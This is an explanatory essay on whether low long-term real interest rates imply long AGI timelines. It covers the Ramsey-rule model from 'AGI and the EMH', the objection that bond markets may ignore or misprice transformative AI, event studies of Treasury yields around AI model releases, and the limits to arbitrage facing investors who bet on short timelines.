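# The market-inefficiency objection to inferring AGI timelines from interest rates

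## The argument from interest rates and the three doubts about it

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change as large as the industrial revolution. Most forecasters build their timelines by extending trends in computing power or by asking machine-learning researchers. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, proposed using the bond market instead in *AGI and the EMH*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all tasks.) They argued that investors who expected transformative AI would push long-term interest rates up. Since those rates were low, they concluded that investors did not expect it within 30 to 50 years.

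Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) have since cited the argument in a paper on the natural rate of interest, the rate that central banks treat as neutral for the economy. A persistent objection to the argument is that investors may be wrong about AI or have no view on it, in which case low rates are a poor reason to change a timeline.

### Why transformative AI would raise real rates

A real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. A lender who earns 5% in a year when prices rise 3% can buy about 2% more at the end. Chow and colleagues measure real rates using the yields of inflation-linked government bonds, so they don't have to estimate the inflation rate that investors expect. In the United States, these bonds are TIPS, Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation.

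The real rate is the price that brings saving and borrowing into balance, so it rises when people become less willing to save. Economists summarise two of the main influences on it in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption over the same period. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes the chance that they will not live to see it. The term σ measures how much people care about keeping their consumption steady over time. An extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, and the larger σ is, the faster its value falls.

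In the paper's example, ρ is 1% and σ is 1, so growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, so they will lend only at a very high rate. No real rate in the paper's data ever exceeded 5%.

A large jump in growth would raise the rate substantially even at the low end of the usual range for σ. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the inverse of this σ and give a usual range equivalent to 0.5 to 5 here. At 0.5, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would add 14 percentage points to the rate.

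The same paper defines transformative AI by its two possible outcomes. Aligned AI, whose goals match human values, raises world economic growth above 30% a year. Unaligned AI causes human extinction. The risk of extinction raises the interest rate through ρ. The post gives the example of someone who believes humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year and can borrow $10 at a real rate of zero. Half the time nobody will be alive to collect, so the expected repayment is only $5. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when the borrower owes $20 if humanity survives and the expected repayment is $10.

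The prospect of either extinction or rapid growth would push interest rates in the same direction, so the argument uses them rather than share prices as a gauge. Extinction would make shares worthless. Rapid growth would raise company profits, but also the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, so even good news about AI could raise or lower the average share price.

### The 2023 estimate

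The Ramsey rule in its simple form assumes that everyone knows future growth for certain. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so for their estimate the authors used the more general Euler equation, which for a single period reads:

1 = β · s · E[u′(C₁) / u′(C₀)] · (1 + r)

β is a discount for impatience, s is the probability of surviving the period, and u′(C) is the value of one more unit of consumption to someone who already consumes C. The symbol E takes the average over possible futures. A future in which people are poor counts heavily in that average, because money is worth most there. A future of abundance hardly counts.

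For the timeline they took the 2022 forecast of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose estimates many people in AI safety use as a benchmark. They smoothed it into a yearly probability of arrival of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. On arrival, the model gives a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. Until then the economy grows at 1.8%. They kept ρ at 1% and σ at 1, and varied the timeline:

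| Assumed timeline | Model's 30-year real rate | Increase over no transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 2.8% | none |
| 10% chance by 2043 | 3.3% | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 3.9% | 1.1 points |
| Cotra's timeline (45% by 2043) | 5.9% | 3.1 points |
| Even chance within ten years | 9.3% | 6.5 points |
| Even chance within five years | 15.8% | 13.0 points |

The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and averaged 0.7% over that year. (It has since risen, to 2.75% at the end of March 2026 by Halperin's reading in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).) The model's predicted rate is too high even in the first row, as the authors acknowledge. They attribute this to the model's simplicity, since it leaves out precautionary saving, for example, and they base their argument on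 the differences between rows.

The modelled interest rate depends mainly on the chance that the world stays normal until the bond matures. Raising the chance of extinction on arrival from 0% to 100% moves the rate under Cotra's timeline only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Under Cotra's yearly probabilities, the chance that 2052 ends without transformative AI is 0.98⁸ × 0.97⁶ × 0.96¹⁶, or about 37%. If arrival always means extinction, a 30-year bond is worth something only in that 37% of futures. To make up for the other 63%, it has to pay about 3.4% more each year, and 1.028 × 1.034 gives 1.063, which matches the model's 6.3%. If arrival means abundance instead, the bond pays out to people who scarcely need the money, so the rate is nearly the same.

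The table also shows the limits of the argument. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add half a point to the 30-year rate. That rate rose by two points during 2022, which the authors attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Nobody could distinguish a half-point effect of AI from movements that large. The evidence is strongest against the view that transformative AI is more likely than not within ten years. The authors therefore conclude that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines that short, but only that they were not giving particularly high odds over 30 to 50 years.

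### Long timelines or a mistaken market

The argument relies on the efficient market hypothesis, the EMH of the post's title, to get from what investors expect to what is likely to happen. This is the claim that prices already reflect public information, so no one can expect to beat the market by using it. Under this hypothesis, a price may well turn out to be wrong, but nobody can tell beforehand in which direction.

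Markets can be expected to correct wrong prices because traders profit by doing so. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin gives the example of General Motors. Anyone certain that the company's profits were about to jump would buy the shares at once, and the buying would push the price to the correct level. He adds that this gets harder for a buyer who is unsure or who lacks the capital to move the price. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage, the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price.

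The EMH is hard to test because showing that a price is wrong requires a theory of what the right price is, and when the two disagree, either may be wrong. The economist Eugene Fama described this in 1970 as the joint hypothesis problem. Someone who is sure that transformative AI is close, and who sees a real rate of 1.6%, can conclude either that investors are wrong or that the Ramsey rule is.

Chow and colleagues regard the rule as secure, so they conclude that either the market is right and timelines are long, or the market is badly underestimating how soon the technology will arrive. If the market is wrong, they say, people with short timelines should bet that real rates will rise, or borrow cheaply now to pay for things they care about, such as AI safety research.

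Some readers took the first branch without hesitation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists low rates among its evidence and calls a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. A one-year rate reflects expected growth over one year, so it is nearly useless here. The relevant figure is the 30-year rate of 1.6%, which the paper also gives. Those who proposed the fork were more careful. They lean towards the first branch because they think market efficiency is a reasonable starting assumption, but they allow that limits to arbitrage could be keeping rates too low. They offer their argument as one model to weigh among several.

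Other critics dispute the link between growth and interest rates. Some argue, for instance, that AI could enrich the owners of risky assets and leave the buyers of safe bonds poorer, one of several mechanisms that Andrews and Farboodi (2026) discuss in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Proponents of the market-inefficiency objection accept the link. They take the second branch of the fork, so they agree with Chow and colleagues that markets do not expect transformative AI and dispute only what anyone should conclude from that.

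### The three doubts

The objection combines three doubts, and readers raised versions of all three in the comments on *AGI and the EMH*. It helps to check them in order.

One doubt is whether investors have considered when transformative AI might arrive. A price pools the judgements of the people who trade, so if bond traders have never thought about the question, the low rate reflects a lack of opinion more than a belief that transformative AI is not coming soon.

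Some investors may think transformative AI within about ten years is probable enough to justify a trade, yet still not move bond prices. They may control too little money to matter in a market as large as US government debt. They may also decline the bet, because it pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the winnings.

The bond market may not forecast AGI well. Investors can be attentive and well funded and still misjudge an unprecedented technology. The commenters argued at length over whether share prices had reacted late to Covid-19 in February 2020, and a pandemic is far more familiar to investors than AGI.

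The order of the checks matters because each depends on the one before. The wealth of believers matters only if there are believers, and traders' good forecasting record on other questions is weak evidence about a question they have not considered.

### What is at stake, in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the checks. Write "near" for the hypothesis that transformative AI will arrive within about ten years, and "low" for the observation that long-term real rates are within their usual range. Then:

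P(near | low) = P(low | near) × P(near) / [P(low | near) × P(near) + P(low | not near) × P(not near)]

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that transformative AI is near, and that interest rates would be low with 95% probability if it is not near. The remaining input is the probability that rates would be low even if it is near.

If the market is good at anticipating transformative AI, the probability of low rates when it is close is small, say 10%. The posterior for someone who started at 50% is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. If the market is likely to miss transformative AI even when it is close, the probability of low rates might be 70%, and the posterior falls only to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%. At 95%, low rates would be equally likely whether or not transformative AI was close, so they should not change the estimate at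 all.

People who start with a different probability can do the same calculation using odds. In the first case, low rates multiply the odds that AGI is near by 0.10/0.95, which is between one tenth and one ninth. In the second case, they multiply those odds by 0.70/0.95, or about three quarters.

The whole objection therefore concerns one number, P(low | near), which the checks help to estimate. If transformative AI is near, the prospect of it will raise rates only if investors have considered it, believers can move the price, and the market's forecast is roughly right. If each of these conditions has a two-in-three chance, assuming the ones before it hold, all three hold about 30% of the time. Rates then stay low the other 70% of the time, and the posterior is 42%. To bring P(low | near) down to 10%, each condition would need a probability of about 97%. Moderate doubt about every condition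 is enough to remove most of the argument's force, even for someone who finds no single doubt convincing.

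## Checking whether bond investors have considered transformative AI

In a widely discussed reply to *AGI and the EMH*, posted on both the EA Forum and LessWrong, a reader doubted that bond traders had judged transformative AI unlikely, writing that "their heads don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all."

The commenter argued that share prices predict company profits fairly well because many people study companies' products, managers and customers, and because investors give more money to the traders who do this well. The commenter saw no comparable work on transformative AI behind bond prices, and predicted that anyone who could read trading firms' internal messages would find no discussion of how AI timelines affect interest rates.

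A bond desk that forecasts the 30-year real rate from central-bank policy, government borrowing and economic growth of about 2% a year will reach the same figure whether its analysts have studied transformative AI and dismissed it or never considered it. An outsider who sees only the rate can't tell which happened, but the difference matters for inferring timelines. If the analysts studied the question, they may have had good reasons for dismissing transformative AI, so the low rate is evidence against short timelines. If they never considered it, the low rate isn't evidence, because the desk would have forecast the same rate even if transformative AI were five years away.

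### The replies

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish replied in the comments that many investors were already thinking about AGI. They cited Cathie Wood, an asset manager who expected AGI within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise economic growth to 30–50% a year. They also cited Masayoshi Son, who raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

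Wood is a good counterexample, since she had both a short timeline and explosive growth in mind. Son's date was 24 years away, which gave him little reason to bet on transformative AI within ten years. Both are known for investing in technology companies, so neither case shows that government bond traders had considered the question. The commenter had also accepted that an occasional trader might hold such views, and doubted only that their trades could move the price.

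The authors also replied that the objection would apply to any mispricing. Anyone who bets that a price is wrong believes that other investors have missed something, and makes money only when those investors change their minds. If needing others to change their minds were enough to stop a correction, nobody should ever bet on one. Government bonds also trade in some of the most liquid markets in the world. The authors asked their critics to explain why AI was different.

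One possible answer is that traders usually learn from losses. An analyst who misjudges a company's profits finds out at the next quarterly report, and investors move their money elsewhere. A bond desk that ignores transformative AI may lose nothing for years, so investors have little reason to move their money to a desk that has considered it.

Another reader argued that denying traders had thought about the question meant rejecting the EMH. The arguments about AI timelines are public and suggest a profitable trade, so in an efficient market someone would already have acted on them. On this view, traders' ignorance does not explain the low rate, because it is itself an inefficiency that needs explaining. When someone suggested that traders might be silent because no workable trade existed, the reader replied that firms would then have studied the trade and rejected it, and that their internal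 messages would show this.

The reader is right that the comment conflicts with the EMH. But the two sides disagree about the EMH itself, so it cannot show that traders have considered transformative AI. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Halperin described a less strict version of market efficiency, in which someone has to do the costly work of gathering information before prices can reflect it, and earns a return for doing so. This allows for a period when nobody has done that work yet.

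The same reader pointed out that investors were clearly thinking hard about AI, including what ChatGPT meant for search engines. But an analyst can estimate how much advertising revenue a chatbot will take from Google without considering whether AI might make the economy grow by 30% a year or drive humanity extinct.

### What investors have said since 2023

Halperin told the podcast that very few people in finance had been thinking about transformative AI two or three years earlier, and that the ideas were still spreading. Investment banks had begun to publish research on the growth of data centres and on how AI could affect long-run growth. Their average ten-year growth forecast had hardly changed, though a few individual forecasters were much more bullish. The economists who write these forecasts therefore seem to have considered transformative AI and rejected it rather than overlooked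 it, but this is weaker evidence about what traders think.

A survey could settle much of the question of whether bond investors have considered transformative AI, but Halperin said he had not seen a definitive one. To be useful, it would have to ask investors for the probability of 30% growth or human extinction by a given date, and let them answer that they had never considered it. Questions about AI shares or productivity would measure interest in an AI boom rather than whether investors had considered either of those outcomes.

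An episode in February 2026 suggests that investors do react to AI scenarios. Citrini, a financial research firm, published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the layoffs reduce consumer spending, and firms respond to weak demand by investing in still more AI. Output keeps rising while income from work almost vanishes. The essay spread widely and share prices fell. David Beckworth, who discussed it with Halperin for the Mercatus Center, said that the market "allegedly" responded to the essay and that the timing was consistent with this.

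Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, but it can also support the objection. If the essay, a story about the future, did move prices, many investors had probably not thought that story through before. The story was about unemployment and collapsing demand, and the discussion did not mention 30% growth or extinction. Bonds also did not react as they would to news of transformative AI. According to ConvexTrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026), the 30-year real yield fell from 2.63% to 2.43% during February, whatever the cause.

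### Bond yields around AI model releases

If bond traders ignored AI, yields should behave the same around major AI model releases as at any other time. Andrews and Farboodi tested this using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

Yields on US government bonds fell around these releases. The average fall exceeded 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. The fall tended to begin two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders get early access to new models.

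Many other things moved bond yields in those three years, so the authors ran two main tests of whether chance could explain the pattern. For the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and repeated the calculation for each set. This treats the timing of releases within a year as random, which would be wrong if one lab's release prompts another's. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and sliding the bond data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days, but it is valid only if yields behaved similarly throughout the period.

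They also used Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives p-values corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

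| Releases | Trading days before and after | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and for releases that brought the AGI forecast forward, but it is weaker over the longer window. The result holds when any single date is removed, but it loses statistical significance when some combinations of two or three dates are removed. Trading volume in government bonds did not change systematically around the releases, and neither did Nvidia's share price, apart from brief movements early in the window. It is a little odd that news about AI should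 move government bonds but not the share price of the leading maker of AI chips.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. But their definition is broader than the one used here. It covers any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, so an investor could take it seriously without ever considering 30% growth.

The direction of the change is also a problem, because under the Ramsey rule, news that brings either explosive growth or extinction closer should raise yields, and these fell. In a simple version of the standard model, the fall would mean that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. The calculation sets σ at 2, so a drop of 0.049 points in growth lowers the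 interest rate by 0.098 points.

Either explanation is hard to believe if it has to account for the full effect. Over 30 releases, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by about 2.9 percentage points. Since a probability cannot go below zero, investors would have needed to put it at almost 3% in November 2022, unless other news raised it in between. Cotra's timeline, which most investors would have thought extreme, started at 2%. The authors call the implied changes surprisingly large.

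They also found that a change in the odds of extinction or abundance cannot be the whole explanation. Both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would be worthless to their owners in those futures, so a change in the odds should move both prices by the same proportion. But at longer maturities, the ratio between the two prices changed around the releases.

Yields could also fall on good news for other reasons. AI might enrich wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and put some of it into safe bonds. Or faster growth might make the government's debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron develop the second idea in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), using official budget estimates. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower over a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has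 the opposite effect, leaving more money to pay bondholders. The economists calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower ordinary bond yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account.

On that estimate, by simple proportion, investors would have to expect only about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth a year to produce a fall of 9 basis points. An earlier version of the release study, with 17 releases, found a fall of that size over fifteen days. Andrews and Farboodi see little support for this explanation in their data, because the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases. But the estimate shows how bond prices could respond to AI news even if investors weren't considering anything transformative.

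*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the earlier version of the study to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The sample had 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the effect across all releases was close to zero. The rise was less certain than the fall.

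This makes it harder to infer investors' views on AGI from the yields. Metaculus forecasts of AGI shifted similarly around both kinds of release, yet bonds moved in opposite directions. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the AGI forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with the pattern in the table. Traders may have been reacting to who would profit from the technology, how it would spread, or how much companies would borrow to use it. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, so the disagreement may depend on which releases a study includes.

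### The rise in real yields

Real yields have risen substantially since the argument first appeared. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), the 30-year real yield averaged −0.44% in November 2021, 1.40% in December 2022 and 2.73% in May 2026. The yield reached 2.97% in July, which Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) describes as the highest since the US Treasury reintroduced the 30-year inflation-linked bond in 2010. Halperin's figure of 2.75% for 31 March 2026 was a single day's reading; the March average was 2.62%.

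Ten-year real yields rose from an average of 2.04% in May to 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). By early December they were 2.95%, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

Higher expected inflation is an unlikely explanation, because real yields already exclude it. Morningstar (2026) notes that the inflation rate implied by 30-year bonds had stayed near 2.3% for five years. Inflation can still affect real yields indirectly if traders expect central banks to raise interest rates in response. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real yields jumping after the start of the US-Iran war, which pushed up prices.

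Government borrowing is another candidate. PIMCO, one of the largest bond investors, pointed to rising deficits in August 2026. US government debt passed $40 trillion that month, having more than doubled in a decade.

AI companies are borrowing heavily too. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Halperin said in March that this demand for capital was probably already pushing up interest rates. That can happen even if no one in the bond market has a view on AGI. A pension fund may ask for a higher yield simply because so many bonds are on sale. Part of the rise may therefore come from AI without reflecting what bond investors expect from it.

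Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, gave the explanation closest to the original theory. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports that he suggested investors might be anticipating "a better productivity cycle" from spending on AI. He added that this view was getting less attention than worries about inflation and debt. A better productivity cycle would also be a much smaller change than transformative AI. In the same month Ashok Bhatia, an investment chief at Neuberger, told Reuters that growth of 1.5% to 2% was solid and that higher real yields could start to threaten it.

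The size of the increase puts an upper limit on the probability these investors could be assigning to transformative AI. The 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and about 3% in the summer of 2026. If AI expectations caused the whole 1.4-point increase and had contributed nothing before, the 2023 model would put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at slightly more than 20%. In the same model, a 50% chance within ten years would have added 6.5 points.

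Smaller effects would be hard to detect. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that even 5% growth would be difficult to read from interest rates.

In January 2023, a reader who agreed with the "no probability" comment asked whether Bloomberg had published any opinion pieces debating extinction or explosive growth. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, has since explained to readers of the business magazine *Fortune* why AGI should raise real interest rates. Such coverage is one sign that bond investors have had far more opportunity to consider transformative AI, so ignorance is a less plausible explanation for rates in late 2026 than for rates in 2022.

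## Checking whether believers could move bond prices

Believers are investors who think transformative AI is likely enough within about ten years to be worth trading on. Some clearly exist. Cathie Wood is one, and Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written about betting against 30-year government bonds. Believers can raise bond yields if they have enough money to outweigh investors who disagree, or if those investors see their trades and change their minds.

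### The exchange between Shah, Shulman and Halperin

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on *AGI and the EMH* that the post contained little news. He argued that most people, including most wealthy and influential people, do not expect AGI within 30 years, so it is unsurprising that the market does not price it in. He thought anyone who already knew how unpopular short timelines were should not change their own timeline on learning that market prices do not reflect them.

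Halperin objected strongly that the best-informed traders have the most to gain from trading, so they trade and determine the price, whatever the majority thinks. Another reader gave the example of lithium producers, whose shares soared after hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 although few people knew that the bombs contained lithium.

Shah then asked Halperin to describe a world in which most bankers, billionaires and hedge fund managers dismissed the idea of AGI within 30 years, yet market prices implied it. Shah expected the sceptics to take the other side of every trade and to win because they had more money.

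The researcher Carl Shulman thought that investors who expected AGI by the 2030s and invested accordingly probably controlled less than $1 trillion. Even $1 trillion would buy only a small fraction of the chip, cloud and AI companies at current prices, and sceptical owners would sell as prices rose.

Halperin answered that by this reasoning no price could ever move, and that prices can change without much trading. He cited the no-trade theorem as an extreme case. If rational investors start from the same beliefs, an offer to trade is a sign that the person making it has learned something. The others revise their estimates, and the price moves before anyone has bought or sold. Shulman accepted the theorem but said it did not fit this case, because plenty of investors who dismiss AGI would trade against the believers instead of learning from them.

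How sceptics interpret a believer's trade therefore matters. Someone buying lithium shares in 1954 might have had inside knowledge, so a cautious owner had a reason to raise the asking price. Believers in short timelines mostly rely on published arguments, which sceptics can read and reject for themselves. A lithium producer is also tiny compared with the US government bond market, so a few buyers could move its share price.

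Halperin goes too far in charging that the critics had ruled out all corrections. A well-informed minority can correct a price if it wins repeatedly and bets its winnings again. Shulman gave the example of bets that he and others made after the 2020 US presidential election that Donald Trump would not overturn the result. Partisan bettors kept the odds wrong for a while, but the informed side was paid soon afterwards and had slightly more to bet next time. Halperin pointed out that government bond markets are far larger than betting sites that limit each person's stake. Shulman replied that the odds had also been wrong on cryptocurrency markets without such limits. A larger market attracts more skilled traders, but each of them also needs more money to move it.

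### How much capital it would take

A simple model shows what believers could achieve if nobody learned from their trades. Suppose that every investor bets on bonds in proportion to the gap between the market yield and the yield they think is right. Investors who can bear more risk make larger bets. The bets for and against bonds balance when the yield equals the average of investors' views, weighted by the risk they can bear:

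y = w × 5.9% + (1 − w) × 2.8%

Here y is the 30-year real yield and w is the believers' share of risk-bearing capital. The two rates come from the 2023 model. The believers' rate is based on Cotra's timeline, and the sceptics' rate on the assumption of no transformative AI.

| Believers' share of capital | Size of their bets relative to capital, compared with sceptics | Effect on the yield |
|---|---|---|
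| 1% | Same | 3 basis points |
| 10% | Same | 31 basis points |
| 1% | Ten times as large | 28 basis points |
| 5% | Ten times as large | 107 basis points |

In the third row, the believers' weight is 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%. Believers can therefore make up for having a small share of the money by betting more boldly, as Halperin's argument requires. But 28 basis points is little more than the 30-year real yield fell in February 2026 alone, so an observer would struggle to notice a change of that size.

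In the first row, the yield contains little more information than a wealth-weighted poll of investors. Someone who knew that 99% of the money belonged to sceptics could have predicted a yield of 2.83% without looking at the market. Shah's point holds in that case, and treating the low yield as further evidence beyond investors' known scepticism would be double counting. The yield becomes more informative than a poll if better-informed investors bet more heavily, or if others learn from them.

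In the model, all capital can respond to prices. In practice, regulations push banks and pension funds to hold government bonds almost regardless of yield. Believers' share of the capital that does respond could therefore be larger than their share of all wealth.

The Federal Reserve's bond-buying after the 2008 financial crisis offers a rough check on how much money it takes to move yields. John Williams, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, summarised the research and concluded that $600 billion of purchases lowered the ten-year Treasury yield by about 15 to 25 basis points. US government debt was then about $14 trillion, and it is now more than $40 trillion. By simple proportion, a similar effect today would take about $1.7 trillion, which exceeds Shulman's upper estimate of all the believers' capital in 2023. A private fund might lower yields by less per dollar,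 since investors also treat central bank purchases as a signal about future interest rates.

### The risks of betting against bonds

Chow and colleagues estimated that correcting the market would be worth about $1 trillion. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds in early 2023, with an average duration of four years. Duration is the approximate percentage fall in a bond's price when its yield rises by one percentage point. A three-point rise in yields would therefore cut the value of those bonds by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of the sensitivity to interest rates came from bonds with over ten years to maturity, so a rise confined to those bonds would cut their value by about $1 trillion.

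No trader could collect more than a small part of this, because the profit depends on the size of the bet. The usual way to bet against a bond is to sell it short, which means borrowing the bond, selling it and buying it back later, ideally at a lower price. The short seller loses money if the price rises in the meantime.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains why such losses can stop a trader who is right. Professional traders mostly invest other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. If a wrong price moves even further from the correct one, the trader loses money and clients withdraw their funds. The trader then has to close the position just when it offers the best return. Traders who expect this to happen make smaller bets from the start.

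Bradford De Long, Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described a related danger in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990). Noise traders trade on mistaken beliefs, and those beliefs may unpredictably become more mistaken before they improve. An informed trader who has to sell within a few years therefore risks a loss even if the bond's true value is certain.

A fund with $100 million might sell short $100 million of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20. If real yields first fall by one percentage point, the fund loses about $20 million, a fifth of its clients' money, even if it is right about AI. If it had bet ten times its capital, a fall of half a point would have wiped it out, and the 0.2-point fall of February 2026 would have cost it about 40% of its capital. The large bets in the table are therefore hard to sustain with bonds this sensitive to interest rates.

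Few firms want to hold interest-rate risk for long. Some readers of *AGI and the EMH* suggested that traders at Jane Street, a large trading firm, knew the arguments about AI. Another reader replied that the firm does not make multi-year bets on interest rates, and that anyone there who wanted to make such bets seriously would have to leave and raise at least hundreds of millions of dollars. A reader who had traded interest rates for a large hedge fund added that traders in these markets rarely look more than one or two years ahead, because a war or pandemic could ruin a longer bet.

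An investor who shorted long-term bonds and waited might have made money. A short position with a duration of 20, held from the end of 2022 to the summer of 2026, would have gained about 28% before costs, as 30-year real yields rose by 1.4 percentage points. Costs would have reduced that gain, because a short seller has to pay the bond's interest to its lender. The investor would also have had to wait three and a half years.

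### Whether the bet can pay in time

Even a trader with patient clients needs the winnings to arrive while money is still useful. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argued that they would probably arrive too late. He accepted the original assumption that transformative AI leaves people either dead or so rich that extra money hardly matters, and imagined an investment that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. The last owner gets nothing of value from it, so nobody would pay for it the day before or, by the same reasoning, at any earlier time.

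A bet that rates will rise can pay sooner, but only if other people change their minds first. Jakob thought that tens of millions of people would have to start saving less before interest rates moved much. Even the richest believers could not spend enough on themselves to make a difference. A short position would then be a bet on when the public will recognise that AI is close, so a trader who is right about AI could still lose money.

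Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, had made a similar argument in the comments on *AGI and the EMH*. Market prices reflect future events because traders who foresee an event get paid once everybody agrees that it has happened. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to agree or to pay. Low rates might therefore show only that traders do not expect others to be convinced of the danger within the next few years.

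Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledged this risk in the original post. In a later comment, Chow advised short-selling government bonds only if the market would recognise short timelines well before transformative AI arrived. The authors thought that expecting the market never to recognise them would require both believing in an overnight catastrophe and deeply doubting market efficiency. Other readers expected growth and danger to increase visibly for some time beforehand, which would let traders profit.

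The paper's model weakens Jakob's argument in the case where AI goes well. Growth of 30% a year takes several years to make people rich. With σ at 1, an extra dollar is worth about 77% as much after one year of such growth, and about 7% as much after ten. Bond prices would fall much faster. If real rates rose from 1.6% to 31% when AGI arrived, a bond with a single payment due in 20 years would lose more than 99% of its value. If markets and brokers kept working, a short seller could collect at once and spend the money while it still mattered, without having convinced anyone in advance.

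Jakob told a commenter that investors couldn't count on both interest rates rising before transformative AI and money keeping its value afterward, because if money keeps its value, there is less reason for rates to rise. But money can lose value fast enough to raise interest rates and slowly enough for investors to spend their profits. His argument is much stronger for extinction or instant abundance. Investors who mainly expect those outcomes have little reason to short-sell bonds, so bond prices will reflect their views poorly.

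Borrowing avoids the timing problem because the borrower gets the money immediately. But readers pointed out that hardly anyone offers large, long-term loans without collateral.

### Why believers buy AI shares instead

Shulman replied to Jakob that believers did have a way to profit. He knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon, and they were buying AI shares because the returns were better. These shares can rise as AI companies sell more, long before transformative AI arrives. Some of those investors also thought property would still matter after it arrived. Jakob agreed with all this and said he had only meant to show that interest rates were weak evidence.

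The preference for shares makes financial sense because a simple short sale of bonds can gain at most the value of the bonds sold, whereas a share can rise many times over. Traders can increase the gain from bonds by borrowing, but that brings back the risk of losing everything before the bet pays off. Chow and colleagues mention a fund that bets against bonds with three times its capital and could gain 162% if rates rose by three percentage points. A reader noted that this fund had lost about 85% over the previous decade. An even chance of gaining 162% or losing 80% over ten years gives an average return of about 3.5% a year.

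The best-known fund run on short timelines is Situational Awareness. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024 after publishing a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He knew about the bond argument, since Chow and colleagues thank him for discussing it with them. Yet his fund is famous for its bets on companies. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes its investments in electricity suppliers and Bitcoin miners, and Barchart lists Anthropic among its largest positions.

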